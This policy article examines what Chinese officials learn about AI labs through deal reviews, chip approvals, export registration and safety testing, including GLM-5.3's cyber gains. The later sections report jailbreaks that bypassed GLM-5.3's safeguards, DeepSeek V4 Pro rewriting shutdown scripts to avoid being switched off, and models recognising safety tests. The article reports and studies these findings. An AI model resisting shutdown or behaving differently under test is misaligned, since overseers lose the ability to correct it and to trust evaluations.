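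The only reported subject of the March questioning was the investment rules. This suggests that officials were concerned with a Chinese team selling a promising company to an American giant, rather than with whether the technology was sensitive, though three anonymous sources are unlikely to have described the whole meeting. The difference matters a great deal because officials could learn about the sale from the news, but to judge the technology they would have needed to understand how Manus coordinates several models and which parts its engineers wrote in China.

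A thorough review could have taught officials about Manus's customers, software, data and staff, but little about frontier models, because Manus mainly used other companies' models. Reviewing deals has this weakness in general, because the companies that foreigners try to buy are not necessarily the ones whose research the government most needs to follow.

### Undoing the sale

In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase out Manus products. Manus's founders were then looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August, Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta, that some data from the Meta period would be deleted, and that they would have to back it up and restore it themselves.

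In August regulators also told Manus that they would leave its operations alone once the separation was complete, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reported that the founding team was running an independent company again by September.

In October, the parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent among the existing investors taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026) gives the reported valuation as $4 billion. That is about twice the usual estimate of what Meta paid, so the order did not ruin the founders.

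Peng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that Manus is also reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily. This may give officials more lasting visibility than the review did. A company with staff in Beijing has local officials nearby, and may have a Party branch and Chinese products to file with regulators. Manus was leaving all of these behind in 2025.

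Officials could not fully reverse the deal, because Meta had owned Manus for more than five months before the June reports of a split, and no order can remove what its engineers learned in that time.

### Travel limits on founders and researchers

No Chinese authority has publicly confirmed that it restricted the Manus founders' travel. The Financial Times reported a ban on leaving the country, and The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*, citing that report, says the two men could move freely within China. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal exit ban. Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson said he was unaware of the matter. The commerce ministry gave a similar answer a week later.

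In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the restriction and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. His return has not been publicly confirmed. Several newspapers with their own sources described some kind of limit, so one very probably existed, but its legal form is unknown.

The evidence for other companies is weaker. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). The number of people affected and the agencies that decide are not public.

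New official exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026. According to the rights group HRIC (2026), Chinese citizens who endanger national security while abroad can be barred from leaving the country for six months to three years after they return, with no court involved. The rules don't single out AI researchers, but a researcher thinking of taking Chinese technology to a foreign employer would have reason to worry about them.

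If the approval system works as Bloomberg describes, someone has to draw up a list of names. An agency that asks DeepSeek to name its most important researchers learns whose departure would hurt the company most. If half a dozen engineers who build training clusters were added to the list at once, an official might guess that a large project had started. Requests for permission would also show who was going to which conference, and perhaps who was considering a job abroad.

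The list could just as easily be poor. Officials could copy names from published research papers, which foreign recruiters read too, or include everyone above a certain rank. A company might leave people off to spare them the trouble. Even a perfect list of a lab's best researchers wouldn't show an official what they are working on.

### Why Beijing acted so late

A team like the one at Didi could look at a lab's research and internal tools, which the CAC's filing system leaves out. But reviews are rare, and they start when a company lists, sells itself or handles data in a way that causes alarm. A leak could become another trigger. In July 2026 talks with AI companies about foreign access to models, officials also discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE, a risk intelligence firm citing Reuters. A lab that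 avoids all of these triggers could train several generations of models without a review.

Chinese officials certainly knew that Manus existed before it was sold. Its launch in March 2025, nine months before the sale, attracted wide attention, and Reuters reported that month that the company's assistant for Chinese users, Monica, had completed its registration with the Beijing authorities. The company's move to Singapore was also public, so any official could have read about it.

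If the NDRC had known of the sale in advance, it could have ordered the parties to file for review, and they would have had to wait for a decision before completing the deal. That would have been far easier than separating two companies that had already merged their operations. The NDRC apparently did not order a filing. The commerce ministry commented only after the sale was announced, and even *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary by the state-media outlet Yuyuan Tantian, called the timing of the decision to block the deal unusual.

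The most likely explanation is that the officials responsible for security reviews learned of the sale when everyone else did, or only shortly before. They may instead have known earlier but seen no problem until the leadership took an interest, or doubted that their rules covered a Singaporean company. In either case, the state had the information but had not decided what to do. But officials in China generally have little to lose by asking a company to wait, so their silence in December makes it more likely that they did not know.

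Officials didn't know about Manus's plans, but that doesn't show they would also miss a new model's hacking abilities. Manus had already moved nearly all of its staff out of their reach. A lab that still has hundreds of researchers in Beijing or Hangzhou would find it harder to negotiate a sale unnoticed.

The case has probably changed how founders behave. The investment rules let companies consult the NDRC before they file, and anyone who now wants to sell a Chinese AI company to a foreign buyer has a strong reason to consult it early. Officials would then hear about such plans before a deal closes. Some founders will instead start their companies abroad, where Beijing would be much less likely to hear about them.

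## Chip purchase approvals and the registration of model exports

Chinese officials now want advance notice of some of AI labs' routine chip purchases and model releases, whereas a security review starts with something unusual, such as a foreign buyer or a share listing abroad. Since 2025 officials have asked companies to justify purchases of Nvidia chips, and since 16 October 2026 companies have had to register certain exports of AI technology beforehand. Officials learn from the chip requests how much computing power a lab wants, and they can learn of a model from a registration before its weights leave the country.

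### Explaining a purchase of Nvidia chips

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to stay within American export limits. Washington restricted its sale to China in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, which Nvidia said did not exist. The CAC and other agencies then called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller companies and asked why they wanted H20s when they could buy Chinese chips, Reuters reported in August. The officials also worried that the papers Nvidia had to give the American government might contain information about its Chinese customers.

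President Trump agreed in December 2025 to the sale of the much stronger H200 to China. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers would probably have to apply for permission and explain why domestic chips couldn't do the job. The Information reported that Chinese officials had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they would need. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that officials had told companies to buy the chips only when necessary. Its sources said that by the end of the month the industry and commerce ministries had conditionally approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together, and some for DeepSeek, but that the NDRC was still settling the conditions.

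Apart from the summons to Nvidia, nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, so the exact questions on the applications are unknown. But a company that honestly explains why Huawei's Ascend chips can't handle its next training run has to say something about how big the run is and what makes it difficult. Officials would learn about the company's plans as well as its computing power, months before there was a model to file with the CAC.

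A company that expects officials to cut its order will ask for more chips than it needs. The NDRC and MIIT also want Chinese chips to replace American ones, so they probably read applicants' answers mainly to learn what Ascend chips still do badly. An official could learn a good deal about Huawei's software this way without forming any view of whether ByteDance was about to overtake its rivals.

### From a chip count to a training run

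The number of chips a lab has limits what it can train. The calculation is easiest to follow for a model whose developer has published the figures. The usual estimate of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model learns from. Active parameters are the ones used to process each token, and many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

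DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

According to DeepSeek's technical report, the main training run took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Dividing the run's total operations by that chip time gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second per chip.

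Suppose officials approve 50,000 H200s for one lab. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H800, so assume the lab gets the same speed from each chip as it would from an H800. It could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in just over two days, and could reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the new export rules, in about 67 days.

A chip purchase approval shows officials what a lab could do with the chips, but the lab might use most of them to answer customers' questions, as ByteDance probably must to serve Doubao's users. To learn how the chips are used, officials would need usage records from the data centre or a truthful account from the company. Approved chips also might not arrive.

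### Chips outside the approval system

Import approvals miss any computing power that a lab gets in another way, and there has been plenty of it.

Smuggled chips are one source of computing power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know. Chinese customs officers and police could know more, but a lab that uses smuggled chips is unlikely to mention them in an application to buy legal ones.

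Labs also rent chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training new models in Southeast Asian data centres. The rented chips never enter China, so the labs need no import approval. Officials might notice the payments in a company's accounts or ask the company directly, but the foreign data centre's operator has no duty to tell them anything.

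Chinese chips are the third source, and a growing one. On 30 June 2026, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. 新浪AI前沿速递's *美团AI研发团队发布LongCat2.0* (2026) calls it the first Chinese model of that size to rely on domestic chips for both training and everyday use. An official who followed only Nvidia orders could have missed the project, but the state can also ask Huawei who is buying its chips, and the planners who approve data centres know where many domestic chips go. If Beijing replaces more Nvidia chips with domestic ones, it will learn less from import approvals and depend more on Chinese suppliers' sales records.

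### Closed meetings about foreign access

The commerce ministry has a different interest in the labs because it controls China's exports. In mid-2026 it held closed meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to people familiar with the talks. Limits would have hurt the companies in different ways, since Alibaba and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models, while ByteDance sells online access to its strongest ones.

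These meetings may have been part of the work on the export rules that followed. According to the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the rules in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers from the firm Dacheng who took part said the technical limits for some AI entries kept changing over several months to keep up with the industry, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

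Officials may have learned more from this consultation than they will from the registrations, because they had to find out roughly what the labs could already do before deciding what counts as advanced technology. For example, the draft restricts software that coordinates at least 60 AI agents at once, and whoever chose that number must have had existing systems in mind. The companies would have wanted it high enough to exclude their own products. Officials aware of this could still learn from the companies' arguments, but would need independent experts to tell technical objections from commercial ones.

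The result was milder than the talks had suggested. Online access stayed open to foreigners, and future open-weight releases would get automatic licences. Xi Jinping had backed open-source AI at the 2026 World AI Conference, so the companies may have been arguing for something the leadership already wanted.

### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

Announcement No. 48, issued by the commerce and science ministries on 16 October, combines two measures that news reports often merge. One is a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The other requires companies to register exports of those technologies while the ministries finish the catalogue. The table follows the text published by the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026):

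| | Draft catalogue | Advance registration |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, with a comment period from 16 October to 15 November 2026 | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Technologies | 23 in AI, 5 in biomedicine, 12 in solar power | The same 40 |
| What exporters must do | Nothing until the final catalogue takes effect | Register on the ministry's online platform before exporting |
| Exports already under way | – | Included if not yet complete |
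| How long it lasts | Until the ministries revise it again | Until the revised catalogue takes effect |

The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Companies could still export restricted technologies with a licence. The prohibited group includes AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, and the restricted group includes AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities.

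A company has to register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, when it licenses the technology for use abroad, and when the technology's owner or controller becomes foreign. The commerce ministry can add other situations by notice. The rule about foreign owners looks like a response to Manus. Rong (2026) says the case gave the new controls an important push, in the Southern Window magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (roughly, "No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"). If the duty had existed in 2025 and Manus's software had met the draft's thresholds for agents, Manus might have had to register when it moved the technology to Singapore. Registration would have given officials months to act before Meta bought the company.

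The form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement does not list computing power or the number of parameters, though exporters may have to enter more on the platform. The listed items suit the sale of a solar patent to a factory in Vietnam better than the release of an open-weight model, which anyone with an internet connection can download for free.

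The commerce ministry's stated aim is also modest. On the day of the announcement, a spokesperson told reporters that registration would help the ministry understand the demand for exports, manage them better and prevent risks. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology falls under the rule. The announcement gives officials no power to refuse a registration and doesn't provide for inspections or tests. It also sets no minimum notice period, so a company could apparently register a model and release it the same day.

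### What counts as an export

Foreigners can keep using Chinese models online without the developer registering them. Offering a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, which connects the model to other companies' software, does not count as exporting its technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported this exemption, along with a rule that covers deploying some models overseas. According to the spokesperson, the distinction depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China.

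Suppose an AI developer in Shanghai has customers in Brazil. If it answers their questions from a data centre in Guizhou, the weights stay in China and it exports nothing. If it copies a restricted model to its own cloud servers in Singapore to make the service faster, that counts as an export, but the developer can get an automatic licence under the draft. If it installs the same model on a Brazilian bank's servers, it needs an ordinary licence, and the commerce ministry can consider the bank and how it plans to use the model. The ministry therefore learns most about a customer's use of a model when the developer gives up control of the weights.

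Open-weight models are treated differently because releasing the weights makes them available to everyone. Models already public fall outside the controls. Future open releases would get automatic licences, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), and the spokesperson said that companies could in most cases export as soon as they had reported. Officials will have notice of these releases but little time to study them.

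Models that Chinese companies train in rented data centres abroad may never be registered as exports. If the weights are produced in Malaysia, for example, they don't cross China's border on their way to a foreign customer. The developer's code and data probably did cross the border, so a strict official could still call the model an export, but the ministry would first have to know about the training run.

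### Which models the draft would restrict

A large model would count as restricted if it used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Developers would also need a licence to export a model of any size trained on "important data", a legal category of data that bears on national security, and could not export one trained on the more sensitive "core data" at all. AI agents have separate limits for planning, teamwork and the use of tools. These figures are from the October draft and could change in the final catalogue.

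The compute threshold is the same as in some American rules and ten times the European one. It would cover few Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A newer model trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 417 billion active parameters to reach it, more than eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. The formula excludes the computing power used for reinforcement learning after the main training run, so the real total for a recent model could be considerably higher.

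Even the strongest American models can fall short of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Chinese labs generally have fewer good chips than Anthropic, and they can also get more out of each operation as their methods improve. A ministry that relied on the compute test alone would therefore miss much of the frontier in either country.

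Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Chinese officials relying on outside estimates would have the same difficulty with a Hangzhou lab's model. To calculate its training compute, they would need the lab's training records, or at least the number of training tokens and active parameters, and the announcement doesn't require the exporter to supply either.

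Parameter counts are easier to check, at least for open-weight models, because anyone can count the parameters in the published files. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. Rong gives the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and places Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above the threshold.

| Model | Total parameters | Reaches 2 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 (Alibaba) | 3.5 trillion | Yes |
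| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | No |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | 1.6 trillion | No |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | About 743 billion | No |

Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold by 40%, while GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu released in stages, has little more than a third of the required number. But Zhipu already relies on GLM-5.3 to write some of its own infrastructure software, so it is hardly a minor model. The parameter test mostly reflects how a lab designs its models. A developer could also stay below the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters and lose very little.

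That leaves the ranking test to catch strong models that are small or cheap to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would meet it, since Rong counts it among the world's top ten, although the controls don't apply to it because its weights are published. Zhipu would also have to check GLM-5.3's ranking. But rankings differ and change from month to month, and the public ones don't include unreleased models. Only the developer knows how well an unreleased model does on the same tests, so the ministry depends on the company to admit that a new model is good enough to restrict.

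### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The registrations that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed in the first week covered open-source release and licensed use abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. English-language coverage described them as approvals, including AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which also noted that people abroad could already use DeepSeek's models. "Registration" is a more accurate word for what the announcement requires. Officials could still delay a company informally, much as the CAC has done with chatbot filings, but seven days gives them little time to do so.

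The best evidence of what officials learned is a notice that MiniMax published through the Hong Kong stock exchange. According to 钛媒体's *MINIMAX：完成近期已发布及预期将发布模型的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), the company had registered several recently released models with the commerce ministry, along with others it expected to release. The ministry therefore knew about at least one MiniMax model before its release. This evidence is stronger than that for DeepSeek, which comes only from a state-linked account, because a listed company can face serious penalties for a false statement to investors.

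The notice doesn't show how much MiniMax told the ministry. The company may have entered only a name, a purpose and a planned date, or it may have attached a technical description. It is also unclear why MiniMax registered models it had already released, since the draft exempts technology that is already public. Perhaps it still wanted to license them to foreign companies, or decided that filing an unnecessary form was easier than arguing with the ministry. If other companies are as cautious, officials will receive more registrations than the rules require.

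The ministry can easily check whether a company registered an open-weight release, because the release is public. A private licence to a foreign company is much harder to spot. Checking the technical claims would take people who understand large models, and the ministry's Bureau of Security and Control, which issued the announcement, also has to deal with solar panels and gene therapy. The science ministry also signed the announcement and could supply some of the expertise. Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training it, so government departments could manage such tests. But officials would need the weights or some other access to the model, which the announcement doesn't oblige the company to provide.

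### Models that stay in China

The ministries could learn much more from registration if they added training compute, parameters and the results of hacking tests to the form, and required companies to submit it a month before release. An ordinary export licence may already let them ask for more. The law firm Han Kun noted in April 2026 that officials were looking beyond the structure of AI deals at what technology actually left the country. But even a much more demanding form would cover only technology that a company wants to send abroad.

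The registration requirement affects labs unevenly. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish weights, so the commerce ministry should get some warning of their important new models, though it may know about them before foreign governments do only between registration and upload. The ministry gets no such warning from a company that keeps its weights private and serves foreigners online. Baidu, for example, can offer ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, around the world through an API without registering it.

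In August 2026, 钛媒体 reported that ByteDance was developing a model with several trillion parameters, well over the draft's limit. The article wrongly credits one of Anthropic's models to OpenAI, so its figures should be treated with some caution. If it is right about ByteDance, officials may know about the chips from the company's H200 application, and the CAC will see the chatbot when it needs a new filing. But ByteDance would not have to tell the commerce ministry about the model unless it decided to send the technology abroad, so it could finish training the model and let its engineers use it for months to design a successor without filling in an export form.

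## Testing for dangerous capabilities and the release of GLM-5.3

As far as outsiders can tell, none of the forms that AI companies fill in for Chinese officials covers how well a model can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or act outside human control. To find out, the state would have to test models itself, get results from the labs or rely on outside testers. It had good reason to do so in August 2026, when Zhipu announced a model that had become better at hacking than the company intended.

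### How GLM-5.3 became good at hacking

Zhipu opened GLM-5.3 to paying users on 14 August but held back the weights. The model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, in which a model attempts practice tasks and automatic graders reward it for success. Some of these tasks rewarded finding security flaws, so Zhipu expected the model to get better at that. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not planned for the model's skill at exploiting flaws to grow even faster than its skill at finding them.

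Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reproduces Zhipu's own test results:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Build working attacks on hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Build attacks within two hours / six hours | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 |

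On CyberGym, which tests how well models find software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than the best American models in Zhipu's comparison (83.8% and 83.6%). On ExploitBench, which tests how well they exploit flaws, its score was good but well below those of Claude Mythos 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%).

Zhipu also reported that it had worked with security researchers to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 real-world software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). More than 1,000 were serious, though accounts differ on whether that means "medium to high" or "high to critical" severity.

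A government would find this kind of progress hard to anticipate. Zhipu didn't train a new base model, so the agencies that track chips and data centres may have had nothing unusual to notice. The CAC's list names model families, not individual versions, and the duty to register exports didn't begin until October.

### The two weeks before the weights came out

Zhipu said it would wait two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments in the meantime. The company published the weights on 28 August. A Zhipu manager quoted in 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) described the extra two weeks as a comprehensive safety evaluation.

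Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, but the best evidence suggests it didn't achieve much. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. But safeguards on open-weight models are fragile, and Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified GLM-5.3 after release.

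The licence requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a safety review if they want to sell access to GLM-5.3 as a service. Zhipu itself conducts the review and decides what it covers and how it works.

No public account of the release mentions a state agency taking part in the evaluation. At launch, Zhipu named as partners researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin, Venustech, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Tsinghua and Nankai are public universities, but neither regulates AI. It is unclear whether the same partners did the testing in the following two weeks.

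Officials may still have learned about the model's abilities before the launch. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to MIIT within two days of learning of them, and have encouraged others who find flaws to report them too. If Zhipu's partners reported even a few hundred of the 2,436 flaws, an attentive official could have guessed that somebody had a powerful new tool. Chinese security companies also have government clients and may have talked to them, but neither possibility is documented.

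From 14 August, anyone who read Zhipu's announcement, including the American government, knew roughly what the model could do. Beijing may have had an advantage for two weeks, because it could have asked Zhipu for the weights or for a version without safeguards, while foreign governments had only the public service. It is not known whether any Chinese office asked.

### Which rules make a lab report anything

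China has plenty of official documents about dangerous AI, but few of them require a company to hand over test results.

The best known is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee behind the filing tests, published version 2.0 in September 2025 with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped write it, and suggested that it could become a technical reference and a basis for later policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without new binding laws.

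TC260 published version 3.0 in September 2026, according to AI Safety in China (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Both versions are guidance, so neither requires a lab to tell the government anything.

MIIT's new benchmark apparently won't test for the dangers discussed here. Chen reported in July 2026 that a research centre led by the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's filing standard also has 31 risks in five groups, so MIIT may be building a better test for largely the same list. The plan includes attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which would be useful for judging a model like GLM-5.3, but it doesn't mention tests of hacking skill or biological knowledge.

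The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, already tests models. For its first round of 2026, it invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This could give the ministry test data. But participation is voluntary, so a company that expects an embarrassing result could stay out.

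The ethics rules reach further because they require review before a project starts. MIIT and nine other bodies issued the final version on 2 April 2026. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up AI ethics committees to carry out these reviews, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts.

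Most of this paperwork stays inside the company, with two exceptions. China's general rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, require an organisation to register its ethics committee, and any listed high-risk project the committee approves, on a national platform within 30 days. The list includes algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at stake. A lab could plausibly decide that a coding model skilled at hacking fits neither description.

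The other exception is that a company can hand its reviews to an outside service centre. CAICT has said it will look into setting one up. If a frontier lab used such a centre, a state institute would read about a model before the lab trained it, earlier than under any other official document. The review could still be shallow, because a lab doesn't know at that stage what the model will be able to do. Zhipu didn't foresee how much better GLM-5.3 would get at exploiting flaws, so even an honest application would have understated the danger.

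The NDRC announced on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Standards that did cover the whole life of a system would apply to training and internal use, where officials currently see least. Progress could be slow, since two articles in state media argued against a unified AI law as recently as April, one of them calling it "not advisable".

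| Instrument | Legal force | What a lab must give the state |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Governance Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance | Nothing |
| MIIT-linked benchmark | Companies volunteer | Nothing unless they take part |
| CAICT's tests | Companies volunteer | Nothing unless they take part |
| Ethics review rules | Binding | A registration for the committee and for listed high-risk projects |
| NDRC's plan for life-cycle standards | An intention | Nothing yet |

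TC260 may fill some of the gaps. In spring 2026 it proposed eight new standards for AI agents, including one on testing, and gave six of them priority for the next one to two years. But a company can follow a testing standard without disclosing the results.

### An association that can't demand a model

Foreign governments looking for a Chinese counterpart to their AI safety institutes usually find the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its main purpose seems to be international. AI Safety in China described it as an attempt to engage with other countries' institutes, and found its domestic mandate, its relationship to the government and its ability to test models unclear.

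The association depends on its members for expertise and official contacts, whereas a government testing institute, such as Britain's, has its own staff and reports to a ministry. No public rule entitles the association to see a model before release or requires it to pass results to a regulator.

Some of its members have the necessary skills. For example, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory built a monitor that flags unsafe actions by AI agents and traces their source, and a set of 500 human-checked cases for testing such tools. If the leadership wanted a national testing institute, it could assemble one from these teams fairly quickly, but at present AI developers can decline to work with them.

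### What outsiders have measured

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no model-specific result.

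The 3.6% figure probably makes the labs look somewhat worse than they are, because the count goes back to 2021. Many early models were too weak to help anyone with a cyberattack, so testing them for it would have been pointless. The figure of nine is harder to excuse, because even if all nine were recent flagship models, most major releases would have come out without a safety result that customers could read beforehand.

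The count covers only published results, and companies may have run other tests privately. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly assessed the risks its models posed to public safety and social stability. They link the secrecy to Beijing's caution about such information. If officials discourage publication, the government could know much more than the public does. But the report contains no claim that DeepSeek gave its results to anyone in government.

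Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from different companies on the same benchmarks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It calculates a risk index for each area. The index evidently reflects a model's safeguards as well as its skill, since the very capable GPT and Claude families had consistently low scores. In an early round, the highest index recorded rose over a year by 31% in hacking, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported that the indices had since risen severalfold.

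Any official can look at these results for free, and Concordia can reach some officials directly because it belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety. The results may currently be the easiest way for the Chinese government to compare its labs on dangerous capabilities. But they cover only models that Concordia can use, so officials can't learn from them what a lab is still testing internally.

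### DeepSeek pays for a test

In November 2026 Concordia AI published the most detailed outside assessment yet of a Chinese model. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that the two sides fixed the fee in advance, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model through its API, with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

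The testers found the model less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in every area. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia thought it could make tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work easier for people with little training.

In the loss-of-control tests, the model showed little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts, which kept it from being switched off, in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia urges caution about these results because the model often seemed to recognise that it was taking a well-known test.

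Other Chinese models also appear to recognize when they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported that the Singapore lab Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for awareness of being tested. A ministry's external test could therefore make a model look safer than it is. The developer is more likely to notice this, because it can compare the test results with months of logs from ordinary use.

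On 3 December, a week after Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that the company describes the policy as an internal framework. The policy distinguishes between open weights and online services. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers aren't included with the weights, so every model the company plans to publish must be tested without those guardrails.

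Based on Concordia's findings, V4 Pro would probably fall into the lowest of DeepSeek's three risk tiers, where a release doesn't need the ethics committee's approval. The tiers depend on what competitors have released, so the policy loosens whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model. Once GLM-5.3 was out, DeepSeek could build a model almost as good at hacking and still put it in the lowest tier.

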